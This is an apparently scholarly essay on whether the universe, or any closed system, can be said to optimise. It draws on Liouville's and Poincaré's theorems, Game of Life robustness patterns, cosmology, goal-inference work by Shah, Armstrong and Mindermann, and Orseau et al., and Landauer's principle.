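The theorem is compatible with the second law, even though entropy is the logarithm of a volume, because the volume that entropy measures is that of the region a cloud in phase space appears to fill under a coarse description. That region can grow while the cloud's exact volume stays the same. Similarly, stirring a drop of ink into a jar of syrup draws the ink out into finer and finer threads. Their total volume never changes, but to anyone who can't see the threads, the whole jar turns grey.

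*Jaynes on Entropy* points out that, as a result, a machine can reliably take a system from any state that fits one description to some state that fits another only if the second description covers at least as much phase space as the first. A closed system therefore can't move all the exact states in a basin into a smaller target. If the target has a millionth of the basin's volume, at most a millionth of the starting states, by volume, can be in it at any one time.

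A system with eight states, numbered 1 to 8, shows why. Its rule adds 3 to the number at each step and subtracts 8 if the result is above 8. The rule is reversible, meaning each state has exactly one successor and one predecessor. The target is states 7 and 8, and the system starts once from each of the other six.

| Step | States reached from the six starts | Number in the target |
|---|---|---|
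| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 |

Under any reversible rule, the six states remain six different states at every step, so at least four of them are always outside the target. A reversible rule also cannot give the system a target that it enters and never leaves. If states 7 and 8 led only to each other or to themselves, each would already have its one predecessor, so no other state could lead to them. The same holds even for a target containing seven of the eight states.

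Quantum mechanics has a similar rule. If a measurement could distinguish two states of an isolated system with certainty, some measurement could still distinguish the states they later become. Some interpretations add a real, irreversible collapse during measurement, and the argument would not apply to a universe with such collapses.

Liouville's theorem also excludes some systems that Flint accepts. He defines an optimising system as physically closed, and his builders and his tree are both in sealed spaces. But if every exact state with healthy builders led to one with a finished house, the states with a house would have to fill at least as much phase space as the whole basin. In one sense they do, because the food and fuel have by then turned into heat, which the atoms can share in vastly more ways. The target is smaller than the basin, as Flint's definition requires, only if we describe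 the sealed chamber coarsely, counting arrangements of bricks and ignoring the motions of atoms.

### Recurrence

Even a closed system that reaches heat death may not stay there. In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that, under certain conditions, a mechanical system will repeatedly return as close as we like to its starting state. A small region of phase space keeps the same volume as it moves, so if the space available is finite, the region's successive positions can't all be separate. If we run two overlapping positions back together until the earlier one is at the start, they still overlap, so some of the starting states have returned to the starting region. A slightly longer argument covers almost all of them. The eight-state system returns exactly to any starting state after eight steps.

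The return can take a very long time. If 100 gas molecules all start in the left half of a box, and their arrangement changes at random a billion times a second, they will all be on the left again about once every 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Each extra molecule doubles the wait, and a real box contains far more than 100.

Poincaré's theorem requires that the system's dynamics preserve volume in phase space, and that the system can reach only a finite volume of it. The theorem allows exceptions, but their total volume must be zero. A gas in a sealed box meets these conditions, but a universe that expands without limit may not, because its particles can keep moving apart for ever. Gravity can break the second condition even inside a box, because point masses that fall towards each other can reach any speed, which leaves the range of possible momenta unlimited.

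Our universe might still have recurrences if dark energy, the cause of its accelerating expansion, is a true cosmological constant. Each observer would then have an event horizon, a boundary beyond which no signal could ever reach them. Profumo and colleagues calculate that this horizon has an entropy of 2.99 × 10¹²² k. In 2002 Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind argued that the region inside such a horizon behaves like a closed system with a finite number of states, so it should eventually repeat itself. The wait would be about e^(10¹²²), a number so large that choosing seconds or years as the unit makes no practical difference. Their argument depends on unproven ideas about quantum gravity, but if they are right, the universe will eventually leave heat death and every small target it reaches.

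Flint accepts that anything in a sealed chamber eventually decays, and that in this sense there are no optimising systems. One of his remedies is to ask only whether a system tends towards its target up to some time T. This avoids the problem of recurrence, because T can be much shorter than the time a system takes to recur. Liouville's theorem is still a problem, because it applies at every moment. In the eight-state system, at most two of the six starting states lead to a target state at time T, whatever T is.

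### Ashby's isolated machine

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing System* (1962), he argued that every isolated machine that follows fixed laws performs selection. He reasoned that such machines generally run to an equilibrium and that most of a machine's states are not equilibria, so a machine goes from a larger number of states to a smaller one as it runs. It rejects the states it leaves and keeps the one it stays in. Ashby believed that any sufficiently large isolated system would, in this way, produce forms well adapted to their surroundings, and eventually even life and intelligence.

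His example is a computer whose memory contains random digits from 0 to 9. The computer repeatedly picks two digits, multiplies them and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. An even digit times an odd digit is even, so even digits gradually replace the odd ones. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so zeros eventually fill the memory.

The example works because the rule is many-to-one, meaning that different states can have the same successor. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 27 give a product that ends in 0, but the first digit was already 0 in only ten of those. Once a zero has replaced a 7, the memory holds no record of the 7. The eight-state system also brings all six starting states into the target in one step if we make it many-to-one, so that states 1 to 6 all lead to 7 while 7 and 8 lead to themselves.

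A reversible system can't enter an equilibrium state from a different state, because a state that leads to itself has no other predecessor. Ashby could answer that he means thermodynamic equilibrium, which is a macrostate, and a closed system does tend to approach it. But then his step from a larger number of states to a smaller one fails, because the equilibrium macrostate contains far more exact states than the macrostate the system left.

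Ashby's conclusion would be nearly right for laws chosen at random. There are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 ways to give each of eight states a successor, and only 40,320 of them, about 0.24%, are reversible. The known fundamental laws of physics are reversible. His computer obeys those laws too, but a real computer isn't closed. It takes in electrical power and gives off heat, which carries away the information about which earlier state it was in.

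### The Game of Life as a toy universe

We can check whether closure itself prevents optimisation by looking at a closed universe with many-to-one laws, such as Conway's Game of Life. This is a grid in which each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. Nothing outside the grid affects it. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

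These laws erase differences between states. If a board has no more than two live cells, the next board is empty. A patch of 10 by 10 cells has 5,051 such arrangements, and they all become the same empty board in one step. Liouville's theorem rules out such merging in classical mechanics.

In 2021 Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar used the Game of Life to make Flint's definition more exact. They place a finite pattern into a context, which is a state of the rest of the board, and let the game run. A pattern is robust for a property within a set of contexts if the game reaches a board with that property from every context in the set. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts within which the pattern is robust for that property.

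Krakovna and Kumar compare three well-known Game of Life patterns with Flint's examples. A block of four live cells stays as it is, like a bottle cap. A glider crosses the board diagonally and, like a satellite, doesn't return to its old course if something diverts it. An "eater" can destroy a glider that arrives along the right line and then return to its original shape, leaving only itself on the board. They compare the eater to a ball in a valley, because many starting boards lead to one final board.

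Most patterns are much more fragile. One commenter said that changing a single cell usually makes a pattern break up into scattered debris. A block recovers if we kill one of its cells, because the dead cell then has exactly three live neighbours, but it doesn't survive if we add a live cell beside it. According to the commenter, whether any pattern can recover no matter which single cell is changed is an open problem.

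Krakovna and Kumar at first also counted the empty board as an optimising system. Another commenter objected that death and high entropy are poor targets because so many different states count as dead. Krakovna and Kumar replied that their target was a single state, the board with no live cells, and that its basin was larger. This is a good reply, and it also distinguishes their target from heat death, which includes nearly all states.

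They later withdrew the example for another reason. If we add a stray live cell far from any finite pattern, the cell dies and the pattern continues unchanged. By the standard that admits the empty board, every finite pattern would therefore be an optimising system, which they thought was not very interesting. The commenter willingly accepted this result. He imagined two distant planets on course to collide, and said that the universe as a whole would then be optimising for the collision, whatever people on Earth were doing.

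Krakovna and Kumar's objection concerns how interesting the empty board is and doesn't show that it fails Flint's definition. I think it passes, since a large set of boards leads to a much smaller set and still does so after small disturbances. They also left open how to measure the size of a target, which is difficult on an infinite grid. However that is measured, a closed universe can bring many exact states to one if its laws are many-to-one. The argument against optimisation in our universe therefore rests on its laws being reversible, as well as on its being closed.

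### What an expanding universe can still approach

Liouville's theorem applies to exact states. Many starting states can still lead to the same values of coarse variables, such as temperature or density, which omit most of the detail. Coffee cools to room temperature whether it starts at 60 degrees or 90, though a complete record of every molecule in the room would still show the starting temperature.

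The universe may converge in this way too. In 1983 the physicist Robert Wald studied model universes that have a positive cosmological constant and are the same everywhere, but can expand at different rates in different directions. He proved that if such a universe starts out expanding and its matter meets some standard conditions, it approaches a single simple state called de Sitter space, which is empty and expands at the same steady rate in all directions. The one exception is a class of closed models, which can collapse instead if the cosmological constant is too small.

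The reason is that expansion dilutes matter but leaves the energy density of the cosmological constant unchanged. Each time space doubles in every direction, the density of ordinary matter falls to an eighth of its previous value, and in the simplest models so do the differences between the expansion rates in different directions. After ten doublings, both are about a billionth of what they were, and the constant almost entirely determines the expansion. In our universe, each doubling would eventually take about 12 billion years.

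If we describe the universe only by its density and rates of expansion, its evolution fits Flint's definition. Many starting states lead to a small target, and if somebody added matter or stretched space along one direction, the expansion would dilute that change too. The exact states never merge, however. Two universes that began differently still differ in their faint ripples and thinly spread particles, but the expansion eventually stretches those differences over distances too large for any single observer to see them.

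Whether this counts as optimisation depends on how we measure the target. If we count microstates, de Sitter space is a form of heat death and scores close to 0 bits. If we give equal weight to all values of the density and the expansion rates, the target is very small and the score is high. The same choice arises for a ball rolling into a valley, because its energy also turns into heat. I don't see how Flint can accept the ball, described by its position, and reject the universe, described by its expansion, without a rule about which descriptions are allowed. Dovetail's description of attractors as boring optimisers seems right for both.

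Wald's theorem assumes a universe that is the same at every place, and ours isn't. The expansion will carry distant galaxies and black holes out of sight, but it won't pull them apart, so the theorem describes the space between them better than what is inside them.

The result also requires dark energy never to fade completely, and recent measurements have raised doubts about whether it is constant. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, combined its data with observations of supernovae and of the microwave background, the radiation left from the early universe. A model in which dark energy is now weakening fitted the combined data better than one in which it is constant, by 2.8 to 4.2 standard errors depending on which set of supernovae the team used. Later that year, recalibrating the supernova set behind the 4.2 figure reduced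 it to 3.2. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery.

If dark energy fades to nothing, Wald's theorem no longer applies, and universes that begin differently may remain visibly different. Profumo and colleagues also warn that the event horizon might then not exist, or might become infinitely large. Either way, the calculation would lose the horizon's finite entropy, which the argument for recurrence depends on. But if dark energy settles at a lower positive value, the universe will still approach de Sitter space, with slower expansion. We can't tell from measurements of the past which of these will happen without a theory of what dark energy is. None of this affects the argument about exact states, which needs only reversible laws.

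### The improbable beginning

If nearly all configurations have maximum entropy, it is surprising that the universe has so little. Its entropy was even lower in the past, so its earliest state was the most improbable in its history.

Profumo and colleagues explain that the early universe was in thermal equilibrium, but its gravitational entropy was extremely low because matter had hardly begun to form clumps. The microwave background, which dates from when the universe was about 380,000 years old, can make its entropy seem high because the temperature is the same in every direction to about one part in 100,000. Egan and Lineweaver point out that nobody has a general formula for gravitational entropy, so they include it only for black holes and for a thermal background of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

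Izaurieta and colleagues show that the early universe could have had more entropy than the universe has now. When it was one second old, light had had time to cross a region containing about 200,000 solar masses. If the ordinary matter of the observable universe had collapsed into black holes of that mass, its entropy would have been 1.6 × 10¹⁰⁵ k, five times the entropy of the universe today, 13.8 billion years later.

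We can also score the early universe's state in bits if we rank states with lower entropy as better. Roger Penrose estimated that states as orderly as the early universe make up about one part in 10^(10¹²³) of the total. By Yudkowsky's formula, that share is equivalent to about 3 × 10¹²³ bits.

This enormous score isn't evidence that anything steered the universe. Steering brings a system towards a target from somewhere else, and we know of no earlier states from which the universe approached its first state. It has moved steadily away from that state since. If we disturbed the early universe by gathering some of its matter into a black hole, nothing would smooth the matter out again. The score also counts every microstate equally, which would be a sensible baseline only if some process had picked the first state at random from all of them, and no one knows of such a process.

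A designer who wanted living things would also be an odd explanation for the universe's special beginning. Life on Earth depends on the low entropy of the Sun and its surroundings, and could exist just as well if distant galaxies had been black holes from the start. Penrose made a similar point when he calculated that a solar system with life would need a far less special beginning than the one we observe.

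The same arithmetic counts against Ludwig Boltzmann's suggestion that our surroundings are a rare fluctuation in a universe that is mostly in equilibrium. Given enough time, recurrence produces low-entropy states without any steering. But a fluctuation that lowers entropy by ΔS has a probability of about e^(−ΔS/k), so small fluctuations are far more common than large ones. If our surroundings had arisen this way, we should expect to see one orderly patch surrounded by disorder, but telescopes show order in every direction.

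Profumo and colleagues say that inflation naturally explains the smooth beginning. Inflation predicts the right pattern of ripples, but Liouville's theorem limits what it can explain. In 2010 Sean Carroll and Heywood Tam argued that if the early universe evolved reversibly, inflation could not have turned a large share of all possible exact states into the tiny share that are smooth. Inflation would have needed a very special starting state, so it would only move the improbable state further back in time.

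Philosophers disagree about whether the universe's low-entropy beginning needs an explanation. Craig Callender argues that it doesn't, because any account of the world has to start from some facts it can't explain. David Albert treats this beginning, which he calls the Past Hypothesis, as something like a law of nature. On Albert's view, the score of 3 × 10¹²³ bits loses its meaning, because it depends on counting other possible beginnings, which such a law would rule out.

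## Whether the question has content when nothing lies outside the system

A broader objection than Albert's applies to every claim that the universe optimises. Whatever the universe does, we can write down a function that it maximises by doing it.

### A function that any history maximises

The universe maximises the function that assigns 1 to its actual history and 0 to every other history. We could define such a function whatever the universe's history had been, so we can't infer anything about what happens in the universe from the mere fact that it maximises some function.

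The eight-state system adds 3 to its state at each step and subtracts 8 if the result is above 8. If it starts in state 1, it passes through 1, 4, 7 and 2. There are 4,096 possible sequences of four states, so with a function that gives 1 only to this sequence, the system scores 12 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, the highest possible score. If it starts in state 2 instead, it passes through 2, 5, 8 and 3 and scores zero on the same function. This supposed target therefore fails Flint's test, because a small change to the starting state makes the system miss it.

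A function that is harder to dismiss gives 1 to every sequence in which each step follows the rule. Eight of the 4,096 sequences qualify, one for each starting state, so the system scores 9 bits wherever it starts. If somebody moves it to a different state, it still follows the rule from there. The function represents the goal of obeying the laws of physics, which everything achieves. But to state the goal we have to state the rule, and anyone who knows the rule can predict the system without the goal.

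Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, made a similar argument about machines. Certain theorems show that an agent with consistent choices behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. Some people inferred from these theorems that an advanced AI would pursue goals. Shah answered that a robot that only twitches also maximises a utility function, one that gives 1 to whatever the robot does in each situation and 0 to anything else, and few people would say that it has a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* applies the argument to every object in the universe, since each one perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour.

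An even simpler function gives every history 0. No history is then better than any other, so whatever happened was among the best. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, studies how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour and describes all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Yudkowsky's measure at least shows that this function is trivial, because every outcome scores 0 bits.

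Dovetail doesn't regard trivial targets as a serious challenge to defining optimisation, but expects a good definition to make clear what is wrong with them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that a hypothesis can be consistent with any behaviour and still change how probable each behaviour is. A loaded die could produce any sequence of rolls, but a long run of sixes is still evidence that a die is loaded. In the same way, "the universe maximises some function" could have content for someone who thinks some functions are more likely than others, though they would need a reason for thinking so.

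### Why a preference for simple goals is not enough

Simplicity alone isn't enough to choose between explanations of a person's behaviour, though it is the obvious reason to prefer one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain behaviour by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and with a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. For example, somebody on a diet who eats a cake may want cake and be good at getting what they want, or may want to lose weight and be bad at it.

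Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find three absurd explanations that are nearly as short as any explanation can be. In the first, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner outputs the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. In the second, the reward is 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the rest, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, the reward is −1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the rest, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

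The proof starts from the simplest explanation of any kind. Running its planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three absurd explanations. Each absurd explanation is therefore at most those few lines longer than the simplest one. Similarly, putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner's input reverses any goal without changing the behaviour, because the two signs cancel.

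Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is in each situation. Even without this conjecture, their proof about reversed goals makes it hard to say what the universe optimises. If entropy keeps growing, we can say that the universe is good at maximising entropy, or that it is perfectly bad at minimising it, and the two explanations are about equally simple.

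People do work out each other's goals, and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others want and how rationally they act, and that these assumptions could not have come from observation alone. It is hard to see what the corresponding assumptions about universes would be.

### Goals that shorten a description

The main remedy for trivial goals is to require that a goal improve our predictions enough to outweigh the complexity of stating it. This requirement owes much to Daniel Dennett, who distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know of the thing's construction. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

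*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go consists of an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short description and predicts a lot.

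This is also Yudkowsky's test for inferred goals, which he states in terms of message length. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he calls any predictive gain that remains after subtracting the length of the goal's description an "epistemic profit".

Suppose we want to send the results of 1,000 yes-or-no events. If both answers are equally likely each time, the message takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose a goal that takes 50 bits to state correctly predicts 900 of the events. We can send the goal and then the corrections. Stating how many predictions were wrong takes about 10 bits, and stating which ones takes 464, because there are about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to choose 100 events out of 1,000. The whole message takes 524 bits, 476 fewer than the plain results. If the goal predicted only 600 events, the message would take 1,026 bits, so sending the plain results would be shorter.

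The trivial goal predicts all 1,000 events correctly, so it needs no corrections. But to state it, we have to say which history has the value 1, and that takes 1,000 bits, so we save nothing. We can't shorten this to "whatever actually happens", because our friend doesn't know what happened. The function that gives every history 0 takes very few bits to state but predicts nothing, so we still have to send all the results.

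Orseau and colleagues turn the test into a probability. They consider two hypotheses about a system, which they treat as equally likely at first. It may be a device, which responds to its inputs according to a rule, or an agent, which usually takes the best action for some goal. After observing the system's behaviour, they calculate

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of that behaviour averaged over all the agents they consider, and M_d is the same average over all the devices.

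They try this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move according to its last move and what is in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons but sometimes makes a mistake. Converting their results into bits gives the length of message needed to describe the triangle's moves under each hypothesis:

| Behaviour | As a device (bits) | As an agent (bits) |
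|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the agent hypothesis saves about 10 bits over the device hypothesis, which makes it roughly 940 times as likely. When the triangle moves at random, both hypotheses need more bits than a plain list of the moves, which takes 200 bits for 100 moves because there are four possible moves at each step. The method still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it offers no third option. A similar comparison for the universe could favour "agent" or "device" even if neither describes it well.

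The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to a different one. Describing its moves took 93 bits if the observer treated it as a device, 133 if they treated it as an agent with a fixed goal, and 44 if they treated it as an agent whose goal could change. Observers could include every possible goal, provided they gave complicated goals less weight. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a rule that gives a utility function u a weight of 2^(−λl(u)), where l(u) is the length of its description and λ is a constant. If λ is 1, the goal of making exactly those 100 random moves has a weight of about 2^(−200). This equals the chance of guessing the moves, so the low weight cancels the advantage of predicting them perfectly.

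This method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by fixing the planner in advance. It assumes that all the agents act almost optimally, so a triangle that goes straight to a balloon can't be an incompetent agent trying to avoid it. That is sensible for a triangle in a simple grid, but making the same assumption about the universe means assuming much of what we wanted to find out.

Shah objects that usefulness for prediction depends too much on the observer. Many people without technical knowledge best predict what their laptops will do by treating the laptops as if they had goals. The length of a program depends less on the observer, since changing the programming language changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this amount can be as large as we like, so we still have to choose a reasonable language.

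### When the laws and the initial state are already known

Suppose our friend already knows the laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe. If the laws are deterministic, our friend can in principle calculate all 1,000 results. We then don't have to send anything, and mentioning a goal can't reduce that further.

On its own, this argument proves too much, because it applies equally to a mouse looking for cheese. But nobody can predict a mouse by following its atoms, while predicting that "it will find the cheese" takes no calculation. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* therefore counts a goal as useful if it saves time or computing power, as well as if it shortens a description. Orseau and colleagues similarly suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. Otherwise, adding one program that simulates agents would let us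 describe any agent as a device, with only a fixed increase in the description's length.

Without following any particles, we can predict that the universe's entropy will end up near its maximum in the far future. Adding that the universe aims at high entropy saves no further calculation and doesn't let us predict anything more. Attributing a goal to the mouse is more useful because it covers many situations we would otherwise have to work out separately. If we block a passage in the maze or move the cheese, we can't say which steps the mouse will take, but we can still say where it will probably end up.

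A goal can add more when the laws involve chance. Suppose the laws give each of the 1,000 events an even chance of either result. If the laws are correct and complete, the chance that a goal stated in advance would save 476 bits is less than 2^(−476). If it did save that much, physicists would conclude that the laws were wrong or incomplete. Finding the bias towards life that Thomas Nagel proposed would be a discovery of this kind.

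A goal might also shorten the description of the laws themselves. Smolin (2014), in *Time, laws, and the future of cosmology*, counts 27 parameters in the standard model of particle physics, including the masses and mixing angles of neutrinos. Physicists have to measure these because the theory doesn't predict them. If the goal of making many black holes restricted ten of the parameters, each to a hundredth of its possible range, it would shorten the description by about 66 bits, minus the bits needed to state the goal. A goal that predicted features of the initial state could shorten the description in the same way. A claim that the universe has a goal can therefore add to known physics by explaining what physicists now have to measure or assume. The number of bits saved depends on what we take the possible ranges to be, a problem that also affects fine-tuning arguments.

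### No boundary and no disturbance

Even if a goal shortens a description, there must be a system that we can say pursues it. Abel and colleagues list four commitments that an observer has to make before judging whether a system has agency. The first is where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or as part of the world the person is exploring. The observer also has to decide what makes a system the source of its own actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

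The universe fits this scheme badly. If it includes everything, there is only one place to put the boundary, with nothing on the other side. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The universe is the source of everything it does, but only because nothing else exists to act on it as the ball acts on the wall. It cannot adapt, because adapting means changing outputs in response to inputs, and the universe has no inputs. *Agents and Devices* also assumes a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs. The causal test for agents has a related difficulty, because the universe's actions affect nothing outside it.

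These are good reasons to deny that the universe is an agent. They count for less against saying that it optimises, because Flint's definition doesn't require inputs, outputs or goals that anyone holds. A claim can also depend on a frame of reference and still have content, as a claim about a train's speed does. But the speed of the whole universe has no meaning if nothing lies outside to measure it against, as Leibniz argued against Newton's supporter Samuel Clarke. The universe's average density does have a meaning, because we can define it from the inside. A claim that the universe optimises could be like a claim about its speed or like one about its density.

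A refrigerator keeps food cold by heating the kitchen, but the universe has no surroundings to take its waste heat. Yudkowsky shows why this needn't rule out optimisation. Suppose a switch in an unknown position determines whether the world survives, and somebody sets it to the safe position. The second law requires them to get rid of one bit of entropy, perhaps as a photon of heat, but nobody cares about the photon. Even a closed universe can therefore move up an ordering that ranks states by the switch and ignores the photon. The trivial function U can't ignore anything, because a history in which one photon went elsewhere is a different history.

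Flint's definition requires disturbances, and nothing outside the universe can supply them. We can instead compare different starting states under the same laws, which doesn't require anything to disturb the universe. Robert Wald did this in his theorem about expanding universes.

If nothing lies outside a system, nobody can experiment on it from outside. When we see a ball at the bottom of a valley, we can't tell whether it rolled there or somebody left it there unless we put it somewhere else and watch. The smoothness of the early universe poses the same problem. It could be the result of a process that smooths out many different beginnings, or it could just be the way the universe began. Physicists can calculate what a smoothing process would do, but they can't restart the universe from a different beginning and watch what happens.

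### One universe and many solutions

Smolin thinks this difficulty goes to the root of how physicists work. Since Newton, they have modelled things as dynamical systems whose possible states and laws never change. They apply this method only to small parts of the universe and leave out almost everything else. Experimenters try to reduce the influence of what is left out, but they can never remove it completely because nothing blocks gravity. Many physicists believe the method would be exact for the universe as a whole, where there is nothing to leave out. Smolin calls applying it to the whole universe "exactly the wrong thing to do".

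Smolin's reason is that the method produces infinitely many solutions, one for each initial state. That suits a laboratory, where an experimenter can vary the initial state and check the law each time, but there is only one universe. A theory of this kind therefore doesn't explain why this solution is the real one, and all its other solutions describe universes that never existed. Smolin also asks what it can mean to call the initial state improbable when there is only one universe.

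This matters for optimisation because a basin of attraction consists mostly of the solutions that Smolin regards as surplus. If he is right, a statement about where the universe would have gone from another starting state describes only the theory, not nature. His conclusion seems too strong. Physicists test general relativity on planets and pulsars, and a law that works in many separate cases gives some support to statements about cases that never occurred. It still gives some support when the case is the whole universe, though less.

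Cosmologists also get more than one observation from their one universe by treating different parts of the sky as separate samples. This works well for small features, badly for large ones, and not at all for the universe as a whole, which is a single sample. The broadest pattern that cosmologists analyse in the microwave background has only five independent components, so even a perfect measurement leaves an uncertainty of about 63% in its typical strength. Patterns about a fifth of a degree across have some 2,000 components, which reduces the uncertainty to about 3%.

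### Putting a measure on possible universes

To give the universe a score in bits, we need a weight for each possible universe as well as a basin and a target. Choosing those weights is one form of the measure problem in cosmology.

In 1987 Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart proposed measuring sets of possible universes by their volume in phase space, as physicists do for the states of a gas. For simple model universes the total volume is infinite, mainly because there is no limit to how large a universe can be. To get a probability, cosmologists therefore have to make the total finite, and their results depend on how they do it.

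This can make a large difference to the calculated probability of inflation. In 2008 Gibbons and Neil Turok calculated that the chance of space expanding by a factor of e^N during inflation falls roughly as e^(−3N). For N = 60, a common estimate of what our universe needed, that is about one chance in 10⁷⁸. In 2010 Abhay Ashtekar and David Sloan found that enough inflation was almost certain. They used a different theory of gravity, but they also spread the probability evenly over states near the beginning, whereas Gibbons and Turok spread it over much later states. If inflation is the process that drives the universe towards smoothness, these two choices lead to opposite conclusions about whether most universes would become smooth.

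A theory with many real universes supplies a population to count. Smolin himself says that anyone who accepts the usual method is almost forced to treat our universe as one member of a larger collection. But this doesn't solve the problem if the collection is infinite, because the share of universes with a given feature then depends on the order in which we count them. Suppose infinitely many universes contain life and infinitely many don't. If we alternate between the two kinds, half of the universes contain life, but if we count two with life for every one without, the share is two thirds, and both counts include every universe.

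One seemingly natural way to count universes, in the order in which they form, gives strange results in models where inflation never stops everywhere. In these models, new universes form at an ever faster rate. Alan Guth has estimated that, at any given time, universes one second younger would outnumber those of a given age by a factor of about e^(10³⁷). Nearly all observers would then live in the youngest universes that could contain them, and ours is probably much older than that. Cosmologists have proposed other rules that avoid this result, but they haven't agreed on one.

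Smolin adds that, despite decades of work, the many-universes hypothesis has not produced a falsifiable prediction for a feasible experiment. Steven Weinberg's successful estimate of the cosmological constant suggests that this judgement is too harsh, though Weinberg also had to assume how the constant's values were distributed. Even with an agreed measure, a population of universes would provide only a baseline. It could show that universes like ours are rare, but not whether anything steered ours.

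### What a testable claim has to specify

Someone can still make a definite claim about the universe, but they have to supply what a thermostat's surroundings would normally provide. They need to name the variables that define the target, such as density or the number of black holes, before they check how those variables turned out, and say which other states or universes they are comparing with ours. They also need a measure if they call the target small. To claim that the target explains something, they must show what it predicts beyond the known laws and initial state.

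Some of the claims about the universe meet these conditions much better than others:

| Claim | What it compares | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The universe maximises the function that gives 1 to its actual history | Nothing that affects the verdict | Nothing |
| Uniform universes with a positive cosmological constant approach de Sitter space | Different densities and expansion rates under the same laws | An error in the proof; for our universe, dark energy that fades to nothing |
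| Our universe is near a local peak in black hole production | Universes with slightly different constants | A small change in a constant that would produce more black holes |
| The constants are as they are because they allow things of great value | Universes with other constants | A deeper theory that fixes the constants without referring to value |

The claim about de Sitter space is testable without a population of universes, because it concerns the behaviour of a few variables under known laws. It also follows entirely from those laws, so calling the outcome a goal would add nothing to our predictions. The claim about black holes could improve our predictions, because known physics does not predict the values of the constants. The claim about value might also improve them, but it is too vague for anyone to calculate how many bits it would save.

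## Why working analyses take a bounded part of the world

Researchers who study particular cases of optimisation avoid most of these difficulties by analysing only a bounded part of the world, such as a heated room, an insect's eye or a chess program. This makes their work easier, but there is also a physical reason for it. Under reversible laws, making one part of the world more orderly usually requires another part to move the disorder into.

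### Where the unwanted bit goes

*Measuring Optimization Power* gives about the smallest possible case, a switch whose unknown position determines whether the world survives. Someone wants to set it to "saved" whatever its current position. But a reversible law can't turn two different states into one, so information about the old position has to remain somewhere.

The switch is a bit, with 1 for "saved" and 0 for "destroyed". A second bit, the record, starts at 0. A machine copies the switch's position into the record by flipping the record if the switch is at 1. It then flips the switch if the record is at 0.

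| Switch and record at the start | After copying | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The four starting states lead to four different final states, so the rule is reversible. If the record starts blank, as in the top two rows, the switch always ends at 1. Its bit of uncertainty has moved to the record, just as the coin's moved to the machine's memory.

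If the record starts at 1, the switch ends at 0 and the machine fails. Running the rule again with a used record works no better than a coin toss, because the record now holds the switch's old position instead of a known 0. The machine therefore needs a blank record for each switch it sets.

Clearing the old record would turn both 0 and 1 into 0, which isn't reversible unless something else changes too. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that clearing a bit must release heat into the surroundings. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) gives the general rule that only one-to-one changes of state are exempt from this requirement. The minimum heat for one bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. In a warm room, at 300 kelvin, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

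Yudkowsky's photon of waste heat could easily carry more than the minimum. An infrared photon with a wavelength of 10 micrometres, typical of the radiation from a warm room, carries about seven times as much. The energy needed is rarely an obstacle, since a 10-kilowatt boiler uses enough in one second to clear more than 10²⁴ records, but even a small amount of heat has to go somewhere.

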